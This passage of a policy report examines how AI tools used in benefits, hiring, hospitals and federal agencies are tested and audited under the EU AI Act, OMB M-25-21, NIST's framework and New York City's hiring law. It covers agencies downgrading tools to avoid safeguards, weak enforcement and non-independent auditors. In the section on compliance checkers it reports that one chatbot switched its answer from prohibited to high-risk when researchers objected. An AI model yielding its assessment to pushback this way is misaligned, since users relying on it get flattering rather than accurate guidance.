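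That text also gave legal weight to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. A deployer that followed the framework, or an equivalent one, could use this as part of its defence if it had also found and fixed the violation. The framework has four functions: govern (set up responsibilities), map (describe the tool and its setting), measure (test the tool) and manage (act on the results). Users also decide explicitly whether deployment should proceed and assign people who can switch the tool off. NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to the user, so compliance is evidence that a deployer followed an orderly process, even if the tool is poor.

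### Required thresholds, missing numbers

The regimes differ on whether a pass mark must exist. The AI Act requires one in advance, and the bank guidance assumes the bank has one. M-25-21 mentions only an appropriate level of performance. New York requires a measurement but sets no minimum, and Canada's directive has no failing score either. Of the regimes in the table, only the FDA's regularly has an outsider see the number before launch.

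Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid putting numbers in statutes. No single figure suits every use, and a level that is impressive when parliament votes may be poor five years later. The AI Act instead ties its requirements to the generally acknowledged "state of the art", so the expected performance can rise without a new law.

The drawback is that the organisation under test also designs the test. Suppose the supplier of the benefits tool sets a pass mark of 75% for sensitivity, and the tool finds 400 of 500 wrong claims. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. The whole interval is above the mark, so the tool passes. If the mark were 85%, the whole interval would be below it and the tool would fail. Under Article 9 the supplier could choose either mark, as long as it did so in advance and could defend the choice as appropriate.

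An authority that disagreed would have to show that 75% was inappropriate without an official figure to compare it with. The benefits agency could refuse to buy the tool, and a well-informed customer is a real check on a supplier. That check disappears when the agency builds its own tool, because it is then both provider and deployer. In either case, the claimants affected by the errors have no part in setting the threshold.

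Letting an organisation set its own pass mark is therefore defensible only if someone else can see the mark early enough to object. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess hiring, credit and benefits tools, but this would be slow and expensive if there were too few qualified assessors. It would be cheaper for providers to file their pass marks and reasons in the EU database before the final test. An authority could then examine the lowest marks first, and nobody could change a mark after seeing the result.

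### One tool, two evidence packs

An organisation subject to several legal regimes would like to assemble its evidence once. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen job applications in New York and Dublin. In New York, the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women for interview, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. The auditor adds the ratios for race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary of the audit results.

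This summary would be of little use for the Dublin office. Under the AI Act, the provider needs evidence that the tool picks suitable applicants, measured against pass marks the provider set beforehand. Ratios close to 1 are not such evidence, because a tool that chose applicants at random would also have them in a large sample. The provider also has to look for bias that EU law prohibits, including on grounds of age and disability. The New York audit doesn't cover those two grounds, and it contains nothing about human oversight, logs or monitoring.

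The European pack would fail in New York for different reasons. The provider can assess its own tool under the Act, but New York requires an independent auditor. A provider that tested only on European applicants may have no data on ethnicity, because EU law restricts collecting it and the Act allows its use for detecting bias only under strict safeguards. Even if it had the data, the categories might not match the ones the New York auditor must use. The European assessment can also remain valid until there is a substantial modification, while the New York audit expires after a year.

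The employer can still use the same test records for every regime. If it keeps the tool's version, inputs, score and final outcome for each test case, along with whatever group data each country's law allows, analysts can calculate the measures each regime requires without rerunning the whole test. The pass marks, assessor and published summary must be separate for each regime. The verdict must be separate too, because the tool could meet every requirement in New York and still be too inaccurate to use in Dublin.

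## What audits show about these procedures in practice

American federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's seven minimum practices to every high-impact AI tool or stop using it. The agencies publish inventories of their tools, so outsiders can check what they report against the rule. Few similar rules have such a clear deadline and such a public record.

### Federal agencies at the deadline

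For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. These were some of the results in April:

| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 tools in use; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact tool |
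| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one tool; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one remaining tool in use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact tools in use |
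| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact tools |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply or publish an updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact tools than any other agency, withdrew four that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. But a completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer, which is little evidence of how good the test behind it was.

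The reclassifications are harder to judge. The two tools the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant that may well not be a main basis for decisions about people. But the change meant the department no longer had to test and monitor them.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing answers for its high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department had also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending.

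Other changes left the public with less information. The border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been running since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the full practices if they meet certain conditions. The same agency had used a translation service in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

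Agencies rarely used waivers, the official way to skip a practice. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos. Energy classed that tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver. The total is uncertain because some agencies, including Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, have not disclosed whether they have any (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*).

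Waivers are probably rare partly because relabeling a tool is easier. An agency has to justify a waiver in writing and renew it every year, but an agency that moved a tool straight to "not high-impact" in the 2025 inventory didn't have to explain why.

### Tools that left the strict category

The inventories don't give tools permanent identifiers, so researchers have to match entries across years by name and description. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched 272 tools that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of them (16%) were outside the high-impact category that replaced the older labels. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a simpler matching method and found 32 downgrades among about 207 tools, or 15%. The similar results suggest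 that the share doesn't depend much on the matching method.

Agencies may have reclassified some of these tools for good reason, since Brookings describes the new definition as narrower, but their explanations are too poor to tell. They moved 28 of the 44 tools directly to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of those. They moved the other 16 to a middle category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. That category had 110 entries, and the Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries. Das and colleagues also found two entries for PATTERN, a score for prisoners' risk of reoffending. One Justice Department office classed it as high-impact and another did not.

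Many of the justifications depend on the phrase "a principal basis". Agencies argue that a tool isn't a principal basis for a decision if a person makes the final choice. Two of the health department's nearly 450 tools are high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department didn't even list as presumed high-impact a planned tool that would do a first round of scoring on nursing scholarship applicants' essays.

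A dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) closely resembles the case of the benefits tool. The SBA was piloting a system to find fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers told the inspector general that the system wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed and found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact tools. The pilot was also missing from the SBA's first inventory, published in March. The SBA had identified no high-impact tools for that inventory, but it had little basis for that result without a process for finding them.

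The federal personnel office has since encouraged the narrow reading. Its August 2026 memo advises that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026). This exemption depends on effective human review, but experiments show that reviewers often fail to correct a tool's mistakes, and an agency that relies on the exemption doesn't have to test whether its own reviewers do better.

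Brookings found that records for more than 85% of high-impact tools in use lacked some required information about safeguards. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18% of them. These figures describe what agencies had published in the government-wide file, and Veterans Affairs completed many of its answers later. A blank field may mean that the agency did not do the work or did not report it.

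The problem is older than the current memo. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of their automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates about a tool.

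The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count, because the law covers a tool only if its output outweighs other factors. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, which is why the study calls the result "null compliance". The 18 published audits probably overstate how fair these tools are, since an employer with a low impact ratio has the most to lose by publishing it.

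The State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

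The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department. Complaints are also a weak basis for enforcement because rejected applicants seldom know how a tool scored them or other applicants.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. If the city finds only one problem in 17, the expected penalty is about $88 a day. It is even lower for an employer that publishes nothing, since the city was checking published audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

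Public bodies in New York have similar gaps in their procedures. State policy requires agencies to assess an AI system's risks and check its performance, but the Comptroller's office found that the agencies had no specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness (*New York State needs better oversight*, 2025). Agencies largely had to work out their duties for themselves, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). New York City relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

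### Hospitals

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. On these figures, about a quarter of all the hospitals used predictive models without testing their accuracy locally.

Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Independent hospitals with low margins and purchased models were therefore the least likely to check whether those models worked for their patients. Most hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the supplier of their records system, as the hospitals with Epic's sepsis model did.

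ONC, the federal health technology office, reported higher shares for 2024: 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. These surveys rely on hospitals' descriptions of their own practice, and a hospital that tests some of its models may leave others untested. The surveys also don't show what hospitals did after a poor result.

Small hospitals have too few patient stays to test some models quickly, in addition to their financial problem. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year would need about three years to collect the roughly 3,000 needed to test a sepsis model, and the supplier might replace the model before the test ended. Several similar hospitals could pool their results if they use the same version of the model and record outcomes in the same way.

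### The surgical checklist

Most runbooks include a checklist, and the best evidence on whether checklists change outcomes comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province began requiring hospitals to report their use of a checklist.

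| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after it | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complication rate | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario changes were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study, though the checklist may still have had a smaller effect.

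Ontario's patients had less to gain because their death rate was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate with the checklist. At the four high-income hospitals in the first study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected both results.

The two groups of hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders trained the teams while researchers collected data. Ontario's hospitals had to adopt a checklist and report how often they used it, and they reported using it for almost every operation. Such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that staff always completed the checks before the first cut. The teams carried out an average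 of about four of the 13 checks.

A randomised trial suggests the checklist can help even in a rich country. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. The two larger studies probably differ because Ontario had a lower starting risk and used the checklist less thoroughly. An AI runbook can fail in the same way if managers count completed forms. At the benefits agency, someone should sometimes watch a rollback rehearsal instead of checking whether the team has ticked the box for one.

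### Checklists and automated checks for AI

The evidence for AI checklists is much weaker. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners said that fairness work often depended on individuals who pushed for it, and that a checklist could give those people more support. They also worried that teams would treat it as a formality, especially if the company rewarded speed. The study explains what makes a checklist usable, but it didn't measure whether anyone's tool became fairer.

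Many surgical checks have a definite answer, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. The question "Have you considered who might be harmed?" has no definite answer, and a team can honestly say yes after a two-minute conversation. A better item would require the false-flag rate in each group and the name of the person who checked it.

Online compliance checkers present the EU's AI Act as a questionnaire or a chat. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Ten covered prohibited uses and ten the high-risk category, but only four or five covered each of the requirements for high-risk tools, such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The supplier of the benefits tool could learn from most of these checkers that its tool is high-risk, but not that it must set pass marks before the final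 test.

The researchers also ran six invented cases through eight of the checkers and collected 48 reports. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is appropriate, because the answer can depend on facts the user hasn't given. But the reports often didn't include what the missing fact was or how it would change the answer. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 were not practical instructions, and many of those only restated a legal duty.

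One chatbot classified a use as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the researchers objected. Another checker calculated a compliance score from the user's own answers, without testing the tool. The researchers warn that such checkers can create a "false sense of compliance", but they didn't track how companies used the reports, so the size of that effect is unknown. The checkers are reasonable for a first look at which rules might apply, but their reports shouldn't be included in an evidence pack as proof that a tool complies.

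### Discretion over whether the rules apply

Federal agencies and New York employers can avoid the tests by deciding that a tool falls outside the rules. The usual proposal is to require a written reason for every downgrade. Das and colleagues also propose that agencies record the old and new category, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the tool itself changed or only the criteria.

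The Justice Department used the same sentence 32 times, which shows that requiring a written reason isn't enough. Someone outside the team must be able to reject the reason, as the SBA's inspector general tried to do. A broader definition would also help. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be easier to answer than whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision, but it would bring in many more tools, so the minimum requirements would have to be very light.

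New York could deal with its own version of the problem by requiring employers to declare any hiring tool they consider exempt and explain why, so the city would know which tools to check. No one has tested this, but it would cost an employer far less than an audit.

### Missing data from vendors

An organisation that buys a tool may be unable to test it properly because the vendor holds the data. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in New York's bias audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Buyers can ask for a data-access clause while negotiating the contract, when they have the most bargaining power.

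Federal agencies are poorly organised to learn from earlier AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past purchases. Without a better system for recording those lessons, agencies can't easily reuse contract terms that worked or improve their tests, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

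A shared library of contract terms would be cheap and would help small buyers most. It could include a right to test each new version, access to results broken down by group, and notice before any update. There is little direct evidence that such terms lead to safer tools. An organisation can run a silent trial on its own cases without the vendor's training data, so a vendor's refusal to share that data doesn't excuse the organisation from testing.

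### Reviewers without independence

Under M-25-21, the reviewer can work for the agency that wants to use the tool. In New York, the auditor is an outside firm, but the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays it.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. In one group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

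The trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. But false reports are a risk whenever an auditor's income depends on keeping the client satisfied. New York could adopt the same arrangement. Employers would pay into a fund, the city would assign the auditors, and a second firm would recalculate a random sample of impact ratios.

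Outside audits can also work through publicity. In 2018 researchers published error rates for three companies' facial analysis systems, which performed worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the systems and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not in the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the companies may already have been working on improvements. Anyone could also buy access to these systems and test them, which isn't true of a benefits agency's internal tool.

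### Rules without penalties

The public can't tell whether Homeland Security suspended any tools between the April deadline and its update in July. M-25-21 sets no fine or other automatic consequence for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant tool.

FedScoop reported that the White House budget office approved short extensions for five Homeland Security tools under the previous administration's rules. An extension with an end date is better than saying nothing, because outsiders know which tools are late and when to ask again. A stricter rule would have the budget office withhold a tool's funding until its agency files the evidence. That could interrupt a service people need, so the agency would have to keep a working fallback.

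For private employers, the chance of being caught probably needs to rise before the fine does. If New York found half of all violations instead of one in 17, the expected penalty would rise from about $88 to $750 a day without any change in the law. Random checks would also reach employers that nobody complains about.

### Evidence written to satisfy the form

Even a complete form may contain little evidence. In many Justice Department entries, the answer to every question about safeguards was that the owner had relied on the department's "AI governance practices". A GAO review in February 2026 found that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform.

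Safety cases can also fail, even though they have to connect each claim to evidence. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for so long. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Engineers have long used safety cases, but no trial comparable to Gujarat's has shown that they prevent accidents. Their value probably depends on having a reviewer who tries to prove the argument wrong.

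Public registers have a better record of exposing problems than of preventing them. Journalists and researchers found the unexplained downgrades because agencies had to publish their inventories. To make this easier, Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of every change, and separate labels for answers that are missing, pending or no longer applicable. Otherwise a new edition can erase useful evidence. For example, Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race and age, in 2024 but left those fields blank in 2025.

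It is less clear that registers change what agencies do. Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score after years of public disclosure but didn't explain why. A register would be more useful if each entry included a few results that are hard to fake with a stock sentence, such as the number of cases tested, the errors in each group and the date of the last rollback rehearsal.

### Whether heavier procedure deters useful tools

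These remedies all add work, and an agency may respond by not using AI at all. The personnel office wrote its hiring memo for agencies it considered "overly cautious", and for the same reason the British operating model has a fast route for low-risk tools. Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists and found that a risk-averse culture slows adoption, as do shortages of skilled staff and problems with procurement and funding.

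The inventories give no sign that the rules have stopped adoption. Reported uses rose from 2,133 in 2024 to about 3,600 in 2025, and those in the strictest category rose from 351 to 445, although that category changed. Some of the growth comes from better reporting, especially at NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. Inventories also omit tools that someone decided not to propose, so the objection could still be right about particular agencies.

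The harm from delay depends on how much better the tool is than the current method. The benefits tool finds 20 more wrong claims a month than the plain rule, so three extra months of tests would leave about 60 more wrong claims undetected. That is a modest loss to accept in order to find out whether the tool holds up payments unfairly. If a hospital has no other way to detect a fatal disease early, patients could die because of a three-month delay, and it would make more sense to start with a small, closely supervised pilot. In either case, the organisation can save time by dropping questions whose answers would not change its decision. According to the personnel office's own memo, a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption".
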